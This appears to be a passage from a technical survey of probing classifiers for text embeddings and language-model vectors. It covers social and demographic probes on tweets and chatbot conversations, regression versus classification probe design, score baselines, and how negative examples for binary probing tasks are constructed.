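They also report four supervised models: a convolutional network, two kinds of LSTM, and FastText, which averages vectors for short word sequences. These models learned each property end to end, so their scores are a rough guide to how well a model can predict the property from the tweet when trained only for that task, not to what a frozen embedding contains. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

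| | Is-reply | Mention count | Mention position | Reply time | Word repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-thought | 96.4 | 98.9 | 68.5 | 29.3 | 92.8 |
| Tweet2Vec | 95.7 | 86.5 | 66.3 | 31.6 | 89.8 |
| Bag of words | 78.1 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 36.0 | 86.9 |
| DSSM | 76.5 | 78.9 | 52.5 | 29.1 | 91.9 |
| CDSSM | 73.9 | 75.5 | 44.4 | 28.5 | 92.5 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 66.3 | 74.3 | 45.6 | 28.4 | 92.3 |
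| Siamese CBOW | 60.4 | 70.6 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 92.5 |
| LDA topics | 60.1 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 28.0 | 91.7 |
| Paragraph2Vec | 54.7 | 46.0 | 21.3 | 27.6 | 90.7 |
| Two-directional LSTM, end to end | 92.8 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 28.0 | 86.4 |

Nearly every method predicted reply time poorly. Most scores lie within a few points of each other, and the LSTM did no better after training on the task. The most likely reason is that a tweet's text contains little information about how soon someone will answer it, in which case the low scores don't indicate a flaw in the embeddings.

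Word repetition has the opposite problem, since nearly every representation scores around 90%, even Paragraph2Vec, which comes last on the other four tasks. The false examples pair the tweet with a random word that never occurs later in the thread. The most repeated word in a conversation is usually common and a random word usually isn't, so a classifier can probably get most answers right from the word's vector alone.

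### Replies and conversation starters

Skip-thought and Tweet2Vec both score above 95% on is-reply, which makes it look like the most clearly social result in the suite. The meaning of these scores depends on the non-replies, which Ganesh J and colleagues chose at random from tweets that start a conversation. If they drew one for each reply, guessing would score about 50%.

At the time, a reply on Twitter normally opened with "@" and the name of the person being answered, while a tweet that started a conversation didn't need to, so the probe may only have to detect an @-mention at the front. This is an inference that neither version of the paper discusses, but several of the results fit it. The nine frozen representations rank in almost the same order on is-reply as on mention count, with only Tweet2Vec and the bag of words swapping places. The bag of words ranks third on is-reply and second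 on mention count but only sixth on tweet length, which suggests that the similar order isn't just a result of better encoders doing better on everything.

Word order matters as well. In the 2016 experiments, shuffling the words of each tweet significantly lowered the is-reply scores of Tweet2Vec, DSSM and three of the supervised models. Shuffling keeps the mention in the tweet but moves it away from the front. It also destroys every other pattern of word order, so this is weaker evidence that the probe relies on an opening mention. Ganesh J and colleagues report a finding against that explanation in their 2017 paper. They list is-reply among the tasks on which every model did better with longer tweets, and an opening mention should be no easier to find in a long tweet than in a short one. However, elsewhere in the paper they also list it among the tasks with no such correlation. Deleting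 the opening usernames and retraining the probe would be a direct test.

Ganesh J and colleagues explain skip-thought's success differently. They believe that predicting neighbouring sentences in books teaches the encoder features rich in social information, and that its recurrent structure helps preserve them. To support the second point, they cite Siamese CBOW, which has the same objective and training data but averages word vectors, and scored only 60.4%.

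That comparison suggests that the architecture matters, but it also weakens the first half of their explanation, because the same training objective produced a poor score. Tweet2Vec weakens it further, since it was not trained to predict neighbouring text and still scored within a point of skip-thought. Embedding size may also matter, since skip-thought's embedding has 24 times as many coordinates as the averaged GloVe vectors.

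A harder version of the task would compare replies with tweets that open by addressing someone but don't answer anything. A high score on that version would be much better evidence that an embedding reflects a tweet's role in a conversation.

### Age and gender in SocioProbe

In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformer encoders capture the age and gender of a text's author. They used about 5,300 Trustpilot reviews whose authors had stated their age and gender. For gender, they also sampled 20,000 posts from each of four other sources: members of the US Congress on Facebook, other public figures on Facebook, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. They averaged the token vectors in the encoder's last layer to get the embedding. The probe was a small two-layer network, which they trained five times from different starting weights. They checked the results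 with a second measure, based on how compactly the probe can encode the labels, and the trends agreed.

Scores varied widely by source. For RoBERTa-large, the probe for gender reached an average F1 of 80.7% on posts by public figures but only 57.3% for members of Congress. Lauscher and colleagues attribute the gap to formality, since earlier work on the same data found that authors' gender shows less in formal settings.

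Two other explanations seem plausible. Staff write many of the posts under a politician's name, so the label may not describe the writer. Male and female public figures may also work in different fields, such as sport and fashion, so the probe could score well by detecting the subject of the post, whereas members of Congress mostly write about the same things.

To reduce label noise in the age task, Lauscher and colleagues labelled people under 35 "young" and people over 45 "old", and left out everyone in between. A small error in a stated age therefore can't move a person from one class to the other. The gap also makes the task easier than it would be with ordinary users, many of whom fall within it. The datasets have only two gender labels, which Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

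They compared these tasks with a grammatical one, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. DeBERTa, a newer encoder than RoBERTa, was clearly better at judging acceptability but no better at age and gender. Encoders also needed much less text to learn the grammar. Across the tasks, going from 100 million to a billion words of training text raised the average F1 by only 0.3 points, while going from there to the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, added 8.6. The second gain is hard to interpret because the models with less training text were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages. The gain may come from people revealing more about themselves on the web than in an encyclopedia.

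Further training can remove some of this information. After RoBERTa-large was trained on natural language inference or sentiment classification, the gender of public figures was harder to predict. Such losses occurred mostly in the last five to ten layers. Many sentence encoders are further trained on inference data, so they may reveal less about an author than the model they started from.

### Probing for a chatbot's user

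Author attributes can also be probed in chatbot conversations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that linear probes could predict a simulated user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal vectors of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations, playing users with a given attribute.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations, in which the role-played users had been written to reveal their attributes. Using only counts of short sequences of words and characters, it scored between 0.92 and 0.98, and all four published scores lay within its margins of error. It did as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues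 came from the style of the model that wrote the text. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's attributes.

Real users are much harder to classify. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. One has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers trained linear probes on the last token's vector in every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

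With all the classes of an attribute, the best macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was around 40%. With two classes of equal size, it was around 70%. In some of the later layers, the scores still beat the baselines on almost every attribute, so the vectors carry some information. English proficiency was the easiest to predict, which makes sense because it is visible in the writing. Asking a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' attributes from one of the collections worked little better. Its guesses beat always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

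Even these modest scores may partly reflect the topic of conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic often correlates with a person's background. Younger users were more likely to talk about looking for a job, and people in Europe and the Americas were more likely to talk about animals. A probe could therefore beat the baseline for age by detecting conversations about job hunting. One remedy is to sample conversations so that topic and attribute are unrelated, as Conneau and colleagues did with tree depth and sentence length. Many participants in the second collection started from one of 560 set prompts, so they had less freedom to choose a topic.

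The style of a text also differs from the identity of its author, so a probe that detects a style associated with women would misclassify women who write differently. *It's How You Ask* (2026) fitted linear probes to averaged token vectors from Llama 3.2 3B. Probes for features of wording associated with gender scored above 0.975, while a probe for the gender of the name in the sign-off peaked at 0.717, possibly because a single name contributes little to an average over a whole message.

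Most of these probes must assign every user to a group, even when the text gives no clue. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) adds a "no information" class to its probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. With this class, researchers can test whether a model's vectors distinguish, for example, a user of unknown gender from a male user.

### Party, ideology and politeness

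Political party is a cleaner label than age, because a politician's party is public record. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) collected Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a logistic regression at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18 the cross-validated AUC was 0.935, meaning that a random Republican tweet got a higher Republican score than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable, because AUC measures ranking and the 64.4% is accuracy. The probe also had the advantage of training on many thousands of labelled tweets.

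To find out what the probe relied on, Tam broke the vectors down into more interpretable features. Five of the ten features with the largest weights were recognisable political themes. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and energy, and the thirty tweets that activated it most all came from Republicans. Another responded to talk of voting rights, and its top thirty all came from Democrats. So the probe's success depends at least partly on topic. Some of its cues may also be tied to the period, since attacks on the administration usually come from the party out of power. Tam acknowledges that the direction the probe found is whatever separates the two parties' tweets, which may not match other notions of partisanship.

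Authors can also be a confound. As an example of a tweet with no partisan content, Tam cites the "Happy Festivus" tweet that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, posts every December. But if some of these tweets are in the training data, a probe can learn to associate Festivus with Republicans. The usual remedy is to keep all of an author's texts on the same side of the split, much as Conneau and colleagues did with each target verb. Tam does not mention doing this.

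In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) avoided the problem of topic by using no text from the politicians. They prompted three language models to produce statements by named politicians, using 552 prompts that differed only in the name. They then trained linear probes to predict each politician's ideology score, which political scientists derive from votes in Congress. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the best probe's predictions for held-out politicians had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the actual scores.

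This correlation alone doesn't show that the probe can order politicians within a party. If two parties are equal in size and every member of one is to the left of every member of the other, a predictor that knows only each person's party already reaches a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.87$. The same probes, without retraining, also predicted the slant of news outlets with a correlation of about 0.80, which is a stronger result. Both scores measure what the model has learned about famous names, so they don't show whether it could infer a stranger's politics from a message.

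Politeness depends on the relationship between speaker and listener, which Japanese marks in its verb forms. For *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) wrote 56 pairs of scenarios that call for different forms. A linear probe on TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, classified the scenarios with an accuracy of 0.96. The model's preference between two continuations also changed with the scenario in 93% of cases. However, the scenarios describe the relationship in words, so a probe might succeed by detecting a job title.

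Braun's probe for indirect refusal, such as declining an invitation without saying no, scored almost as well at 0.95, but here the model's preference changed in only 43% of cases. Braun attributes this to the test items, whose more polite continuations also differ in length. That could explain the model's behaviour, but it is less clear how it would raise the probe's score, since the probe reads the vector at the end of the prompt, before any continuation. The probe may have relied on some other cue in the wording of the scenarios.

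### Privacy and fairness

Writers may well object if an embedding of their text reveals their age or politics, though not if it reveals the tense of a verb. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, warns that word choice and tone can disclose personal attributes that users never mention. Storing embeddings in place of the text is not enough to protect the writers, because anyone who has the embeddings and labelled examples from the same encoder can train a probe and apply it to everyone else. Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could be used to profile users, and explicitly discourage it.

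Inaccurate inferences can also do harm. *DAIQ* (2025) points out that once a model states a guess about a user, other software may record it and act on it, creating a profile that the user can't inspect, correct or opt out of. One proposed answer is to show users what the model has inferred about them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls these inferences the "user model" and cites an argument that revealing it is ethically necessary. Chen and colleagues intended their probes for a dashboard that would do this. At the accuracies Neplenbroek and colleagues found in real conversations, such a dashboard would often be wrong, and users couldn't tell whether the model or the probe had made the mistake.

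Removing demographic information from a model's vectors would not guarantee equal treatment. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to the end of real conversations and compared the answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342, while individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did. Conversations about job hunting led to lower recommended salaries. Younger users have more of these conversations, so they received slightly lower recommendations on average, which could happen even if no probe could detect their age.

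## Binary, multi-class and regression probes

The designer of a probing task decides whether the probe answers yes or no, picks one of several labels, or outputs a number. This choice determines which mistakes lower the score most and what score a probe can get without using the embedding. Sentence length and tree depth are numbers, but the earlier suites had their probes choose among a few classes. The tweet suite likewise sorted reply time, measured in minutes, into categories.

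### Output layers and losses

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes one weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise a loss. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use the standard one for a probe that judges whether a sentence is grammatical. If $y_i$ is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one, the loss over $N$ sentences is

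$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha\|w\|^2$$

For each example, the loss depends only on the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The last term penalises large weights, and Wang and colleagues tuned its strength $\alpha$ on held-out sentences.

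With more than two labels, the softmax layer gives each label a probability, and the loss (cross-entropy) is the average of $-\log p_{i,y_i}$, where $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability given to sentence $i$'s correct label. With two labels, this is equivalent to the binary loss.

A regression probe outputs the weighted sum itself, $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$. The usual loss is the squared error, often with the same kind of penalty, in which case the method is called ridge regression:

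$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

Doubling an error quadruples its squared loss. Unlike the other two losses, this one has a closed-form solution. If the rows of $H$ are the mean-centered embeddings and $y$ holds the mean-centered targets, the probe's weights are $w = (H^\top H + N\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top y$.

The penalty matters most when embeddings have more coordinates than there are training examples, because unpenalised regression can then usually fit any set of numbers exactly. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, describe a pilot study of theirs that went wrong in this situation. They wanted to predict how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, a sentence contains, but they had only 48 sentences and had rescaled the embeddings using statistics from the sentences they tested on. The probe could in effect recover the held-out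 labels, and a newer encoder appeared to have a large advantage over one from 2021. The advantage disappeared with 5,062 training sentences and a separate test set, and they retracted the pilot's figures.

### Scores and their floors

| Target | Measure | Score without using the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | Accuracy | Share of the more common label (50% if balanced) |
| Two labels | AUC | 0.5 |
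| Two labels | F1 | 66.7% for always answering yes, if balanced |
| $K$ labels | Accuracy | Share of the most common label ($1/K$ if balanced) |
| A number | Mean squared error | Variance of the target |
| A number | $R^2$ | 0 |
| A number | Rank correlation | 0 |

A probe that always answers yes on a balanced binary task gets an F1 of two thirds, because it finds every positive case and is right half the time. In the tweet suite, averaged GloVe vectors scored 66.3% on is-reply. If that figure is the F1 for replies and half the tweets were replies, a probe that called every tweet a reply would have scored about the same.

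For squared error, the best constant guess is the mean of the target, and its error is the target's variance. $R^2$ puts a probe's error on that scale:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the probe}}{\text{mean squared error of the mean predictor}}$$

A perfect probe gets an $R^2$ of 1, and a probe that does worse than always predicting the mean gets a negative score. Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. A probe whose predictions are all three times too large can still have a perfect rank correlation.

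Which method performs better can depend on the measure. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on English sentences, using the last token's vector from a language model, and compared it with the probability that the same model assigns to the sentence. On Dutch sentences, with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had the higher AUC, 0.65 against 0.62. But when the task was to pick the grammatical sentence from a minimally different pair, comparing the model's probabilities gave the right answer 84% of the time, and the probe 77%. The other three models tested on Dutch showed the same reversal. A likely reason is that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its particular words. This influence largely cancels within a pair, because the two sentences share most of their words, but it affects AUC more because AUC compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one.

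### Adding a word vector to the input

These probes take only a sentence embedding $h$ as input. Adi and colleagues also used probes that take word vectors. To test word content, they concatenated a word's vector $w$ with $h$. To test word order, they concatenated two word vectors with $h$, and the probe predicted which word came first.

A linear probe can't solve the word-content task properly. Given the joined vector, it computes $u \cdot h + v \cdot w + b$. For two candidate words $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the same sentence, the difference between the scores is

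$$(u \cdot h + v \cdot w_1 + b) - (u \cdot h + v \cdot w_2 + b) = v \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$$

The sentence does not affect how a linear probe ranks words, so if the probe rates "river" above "bank" for one sentence, it does so for every sentence. Adi and colleagues' probe had a hidden layer, so it could relate the word to the sentence.

Ganesh J and colleagues also joined the vectors, but describe only a softmax layer on top. If there was no hidden layer, their probe couldn't match words to tweets, and its success on word content must have come mainly from the word vectors. Consistent with this, F1 varied little across the nine frozen representations on word content (94.9% to 98.9%) and word order (57.7% to 61.3%), but widely on tweet length (13.6% to 73.6%), where the probe received only the tweet's embedding. As with word repetition, the probe may have used the word vectors to tell which words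 are common.

To keep word vectors from affecting the score, Conneau and colleagues turned word content into a choice among 1,000 words. Their probe learns a separate weight vector $W_k$ for each word and scores the word by $W_k \cdot h$. The words enter the task only as labels, so a linear probe is enough and researchers don't have to choose a wrong word for each sentence. The drawbacks are a larger probe (301,000 parameters for a 300-dimensional embedding) and a narrower choice of sentences.

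The new form also changes the scores. Adi and colleagues' probe got 79.7% on word content from skip-thought embeddings, where guessing gives 50%. Conneau and colleagues trained their own skip-thought encoders. The one with the same LSTM design as the translation encoder discussed earlier scored 35.7%, where always naming the most common word gives 0.5%. The encoders and sentences differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the lower score may well be the better result. A probe that ranks the right word above a random wrong one 80% of the time still ranks, on average, about 200 of the 999 wrong words above the right one, so it might rarely put the right word first.

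### What binning does to reply time

For reply time, Ganesh J and colleagues specify "binned minutes with bin size of 2" in the 2016 version of their suite, which almost certainly means bins two minutes wide rather than two bins. They describe tweet length the same way, with a bin size of 4, and most of Adi and colleagues' length bins are four words wide. Also, with only two bins, always choosing the more common one would be right at least half the time, but most representations scored about 28%. The 2017 version reports the same scores and adds that the task includes only replies within an hour, which makes 30 classes.

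The 30 classes probably aren't equally common, so 3.3%, the accuracy of guessing among equally common classes, is probably too low a baseline for scores between 27.6% and 36.0%. In *When Will You Answer This?*, Mahmud, Chen and Nichols modelled response times to questions on Twitter with an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most frequent. If the average wait were six minutes, 28% of replies would arrive in the first two minutes, and a probe that always chose the first bin would be 28% accurate. That might be why seven of the nine representations scored between 27.6% and 29.3%. However, the six-minute average is only an illustration, and F1 over 30 classes can differ from accuracy. Ganesh J and colleagues don't report a majority-class score to check this against.

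Binning also discards the order of the classes. If a reply took one minute, guesses of three minutes and 59 minutes are equally wrong. Cross-entropy ignores the order too, since it depends only on the probability of the correct bin and not on how the rest is spread over the others.

Here is a small example with five tweets and two probes. Every time is the midpoint of a two-minute bin.

| | Tweet 1 | Tweet 2 | Tweet 3 | Tweet 4 | Tweet 5 |
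|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reply time (minutes) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 21 | 41 |
| Probe A | 1 | 7 | 11 | 23 | 39 |
| Probe B | 1 | 35 | 45 | 57 | 3 |

Both probes put one tweet in five in the right bin, an accuracy of 20%. Probe A misses the others by one bin each. Its mean squared error is $(0+4+4+4+4)/5 = 3.2$, while probe B's is $(0+900+1296+1296+1444)/5 = 987.2$. Always predicting the mean, 15.4 minutes, gives a mean squared error of 208.6, so $R^2$ is 0.98 for probe A and −3.7 for probe B. Their rank correlations are 1.0 and 0.4. A reader who saw only the binned accuracy would conclude that the two embeddings encode reply time equally well.

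Binning has advantages over regression. Each bin has its own weight vector, so even a linear probe can capture a number that isn't a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. Binning also prevents a few very long waits from dominating the training, as they can with squared error. Predicting the logarithm of the waiting time in minutes would instead reduce their influence while keeping the order of the values. But wide bins can make a task too easy. Adi and colleagues' last length bin covers 34 to 70 words, so a probe loses no accuracy if it can't tell a sentence of 35 words from one of 70.

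### The complexity of questions in seven languages

*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) uses both binary and numeric targets on the same sentences. The dataset has 8,620 questions in Arabic, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Russian. About 70% come from TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, and the rest come from treebanks (collections of parsed sentences). The binary target is whether a question asks for a yes or no ("Is it raining?") or for content ("Who left?").

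The numeric targets are six measures of complexity, computed from automatic parses:

- token count
- lexical density, the share of content words
- maximum tree depth
- average dependency length, the distance between a word and the word it depends on
- average verbal edges, the number of words that depend directly on each verb
- average length of chains of subordinate clauses

They rescaled each measure and also combined all six into one score. The encoder was Glot500-m, a transformer for 511 languages. They averaged its token vectors at each of the 12 layers into a 768-dimensional embedding and trained a separate probe for each language, layer and target. The question-type probes were two-layer networks with 384 hidden units, and the complexity probes were three-layer networks with 128.

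For question type, accuracy at the best layer was 97.3% in English and Russian, 94.5% in Finnish, 85.7% in Arabic, 82.6% in Japanese, 80.9% in Indonesian and 76.4% in Korean. The baseline, always guessing the most common type, scores 50% in six of the languages but 71.4% in Arabic. The Arabic questions as a whole are nearly balanced, so the test portion must be unbalanced. The best Arabic result is therefore only 14 points above its baseline, compared with 31 points for Indonesian. At its worst layer, the Arabic probe scored 62.5%, about 9 points below the baseline.

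The next table shows the probe errors from Kokot and Poelman's main results and the mean predictor's error in the same language. The last column is the $R^2$ calculated from these two errors.

| Measure | Language | Probe error | Mean predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Russian | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| Maximum tree depth | Korean | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.46 |
| Average dependency length | Russian | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.24 |
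| Average subordinate chain length | Japanese | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.42 |
| Average verbal edges | Japanese | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| Lexical density | Indonesian | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.32 |
| Combined complexity | Japanese | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.75 |

Kokot and Poelman give different values for two of the errors in their main results and appendix. The tree-depth error is 0.002 in the main results and 0.020 in the appendix, while the error for verbal edges is 0.070 in the main results and 0.007 in the appendix. The larger value must be right in both cases. They report that the tree-depth probe's error was 57% lower than that of a control with shuffled labels. If the probe's error were 0.002, the control's would be about 0.005, but a probe trained on shuffled labels can hardly do much better than the mean predictor, which has an error of 0.037.

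The paper selects a favourable language for each measure, separately for each method, so the results in a row aren't directly comparable. For token count, the probe's error of 0.004 is for Russian, while the 0.032 for boosted decision trees, which use only word-piece frequencies, is for Arabic. On Russian the trees' error is 0.007, so the probe's apparent eightfold advantage shrinks to less than twofold. For tree depth in English, ridge regression on the same frequencies has a lower error than the best probe (0.013 versus 0.016).

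Raw errors also can't be compared across languages, because the targets vary more in some than in others. The Arabic probe's error on token count is 0.037, nine times the Russian probe's. But token counts vary much more in the Arabic data, where the mean predictor's error is 0.078, so the $R^2$ is 0.53. In Korean, the mean predictor's error is the same but the probe's error is 0.073, so the $R^2$ is only 0.06.

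Some probes did worse than always predicting the mean. For verbal edges, the best of the 12 layers gave an error of 0.103 in Arabic and 0.080 in Finnish, while predicting the mean gave 0.060 in both languages. Each language had fewer than 1,000 training questions, which is not much for a three-layer network with 768 inputs, so these failures may be due more to the probe than to the encoder.

### Rank correlation and the number of propositions

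Rank correlation has no units, so researchers can average it over very different properties. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020) averages it over 68 numeric features of 23,943 English sentences, including word length, the share of each part of speech and the depth of the parse tree. The researchers trained a linear support vector regression on the vector of BERT's special first token at each layer. This kind of regression typically ignores small errors and penalizes larger ones in proportion to their size.

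The average rank correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for sentence length alone. For features of tree structure, however, length alone reached 0.70, close to BERT's 0.78, so a probe on natural text can rank sentences by tree depth fairly well just by tracking length. BERT's lead was much larger for vocabulary richness, where it reached 0.78 and length reached 0.23.

After their pilot failed, Li and colleagues designed a study with this problem in mind. They used 6,093 Wikipedia sentences, each of which three people had divided into propositions, with an average of 4.18 per sentence. They fitted ridge regressions to embeddings from three encoders and tested them on 539 sentences. They compared the regressions with the token count and two rule-based counters. One counter, CPIDR, estimates the number of propositions from parts of speech, and the other counts predicates. The last column below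 shows how often each method correctly ordered two sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions.

| | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Same-length pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM probe | 0.827 | 1.36 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B probe | 0.768 | 1.53 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B probe | 0.789 | 1.48 | 71.0% |
| Token count | 0.810 | | |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | 6.21 | 41.6% |
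| Predicate count | 0.570 | 2.16 | 48.3% |
| One annotator against another | 0.735 | 2.03 | |

All three embeddings add information beyond token count, even though counting tokens beats two of the three probes on rank correlation. On same-length pairs, where length can't help, all three probes do clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of token count from both the predictions and the true values, is between 0.40 and 0.49 for the probes and close to zero for the token count.

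Rank correlation and absolute error can lead to very different assessments of the same method, as the two rule-based counters show. CPIDR would be the better choice for sorting sentences by number of propositions, because it orders them better than the predicate count does. But it would be a poor choice for estimating that number, because its counts are off by 6.21 on average, which is more than the number of propositions in a typical sentence.

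MiniLM's 0.827 is higher than the agreement between annotators, but this doesn't mean that the probe counts better than people, because the probe predicts a vetted reference annotation, while the human figure compares pairs of noisier individual annotations. In a paired comparison, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in rank correlation.

The probes also underestimate high counts. For sentences with 11 or more propositions, the average prediction was between 9.1 and 9.5. Any imperfect regression would show some of this error, because minimising squared error pulls predictions towards the average when the evidence is weak. But in the longest tenth of sentences, the probes predicted 1.5 to 2.3 propositions too few on average. Weak evidence is a less convincing explanation there, because embeddings usually encode approximate sentence length. The relation between embedding and count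 may not be linear for long sentences. A probe with a hidden layer could test this, but Li and colleagues fitted only linear probes.

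## How negative examples are generated

A task that tests a yes-or-no property needs negative examples, unlike a task that predicts sentence length, which every sentence has. Positive examples can be taken from existing text, such as a sentence and a word that occurs in it, but researchers usually have to construct the negative ones. Since the probe is given no definition of the property, it learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, and the choice of negatives largely determines what the task tests.

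The binary loss makes this precise. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of drawing input $x$ as a positive example and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing it as a negative one. If there are equally many of each, the expected loss is lowest when the probe gives $x$ the probability

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Drawing negatives differently changes $q$, and therefore the best answer for the same input. For example, an @-mention at the start of a tweet is good evidence that the tweet is a reply only if most non-replies lack one.

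Researchers mostly make negatives by pairing a sentence with a false partner, by reversing a true pair, or by altering the sentence itself.

### False partners and word frequency

In Adi and colleagues' word-content task, the probe has to tell whether a sentence contains a given word. The positive example for each sentence is a word picked at random from it. Adi and colleagues found that picking negatives at random from the whole corpus led models to memorise words as positive or negative without relating them to the sentence. They therefore picked each negative from the words that serve as positives for other sentences, excluding any that occur in the sentence itself. Each sentence has one positive and one negative example, so the probe cannot predict the label from the embedding alone.

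How much could a probe gain by memorising words? A sentence-blind classifier answers this. It receives every input of the task except the sentence embedding, which in this case leaves only the word. Its best strategy is to say yes to a word $w$ whenever $p(w) > q(w)$, which gives an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w} \max\big(p(w),\, q(w)\big)$$

If positives and negatives have the same distribution, this is 50%. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the $r$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the size that Adi and colleagues used for their encoders, the frequencies add up to 1 if

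$$p(r) = \frac{1}{11.4\,r}$$

The most common word then makes up 8.8% of the text, and the rarest about one word in 570,000. If every vocabulary word is equally likely to be a negative, $q(r) = 1/50{,}000$, and $p$ exceeds $q$ for the 4,387 most common words. Those words account for 78.7% of the positives but only 8.8% of the negatives. A classifier that has learned only which words are common can therefore reach 85% accuracy by labeling those words positive and all others negative, which is correct for 78.7% of the positives and 91.2% of the negatives.

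The next table gives the same calculation for other ways of drawing the words, assuming 150,000 sentences of 20 independently drawn words each.

| Positives | Negatives | Best sentence-blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | All vocabulary words equally likely | 85% |
| By frequency | All distinct words used as positives equally likely | 82% |
| By frequency | By frequency, if absent from the sentence | 56% |
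| Each distinct word in the sentence equally likely | From the list of positives, repeats included, if absent from the sentence | 54% |

Sampling negatives by word type rather than by token greatly affects the classifier's score. About 24,800 different words would serve as positives at least once. Random draws from this list with duplicates removed give mostly rare words as negatives, and the classifier still scores 82%. If the duplicates stay in the list, common words are drawn about as often as they occur in text, and the score drops to 56%. The choice makes only a small difference for positives.

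The remaining six points come from the rule that a negative must be absent from the sentence. Words like "the" occur in most sentences, so they can rarely be negatives, and the classifier gains a little by always predicting that the ten most common words are present.

Adi and colleagues' description fits either way of drawing negatives, but their results suggest that they kept the duplicates. A probe that could reach 82% by frequency alone should seldom score lower, yet theirs scored 79.7% on word content with skip-thought embeddings and 76.4% when the words of each sentence were in random order. This evidence is weak because real frequencies follow Zipf's law only roughly and a trained probe may not find the best strategy.

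One can remove the frequency cue completely by taking two sentences, choosing from each a word that the other lacks, and pairing both words with both sentences. This gives two positives and two negatives. Each word occurs equally often with each label, so a classifier given only the word scores exactly 50%. Conneau and colleagues' task, in which the classifier chooses among 1,000 words, also avoids the problem because it has no negatives.

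Even when word frequencies are matched, a negative word taken from another sentence usually comes from a different topic. For a sentence about football, a probe could distinguish "goalkeeper" from "enzyme" using an embedding that encodes the topic but not the individual words. Negatives from the same article, or near-synonyms of words in the sentence, would better test whether the embedding identifies words.

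*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of the word vectors that language models compute in context, ran a related check. It repeated its experiments with the probed word as the model's only input to find out whether context mattered. One task tests whether the vectors of a target word's neighbours contain information about the target. Accuracy on this task fell to chance without context, so the scores in full sentences did depend on context.

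### Near-perfect scores on tweets

For the word-content task in their tweet suite, Ganesh J and colleagues drew negatives at random from the vocabulary, excluding words in the tweet. Adi and colleagues had tried a similar method and rejected it. All thirteen models had F1 scores between 92.2% and 98.9%. Ganesh J and colleagues say these scores are higher than Adi and colleagues' mainly because tweets are short, so an embedding has fewer words to store.

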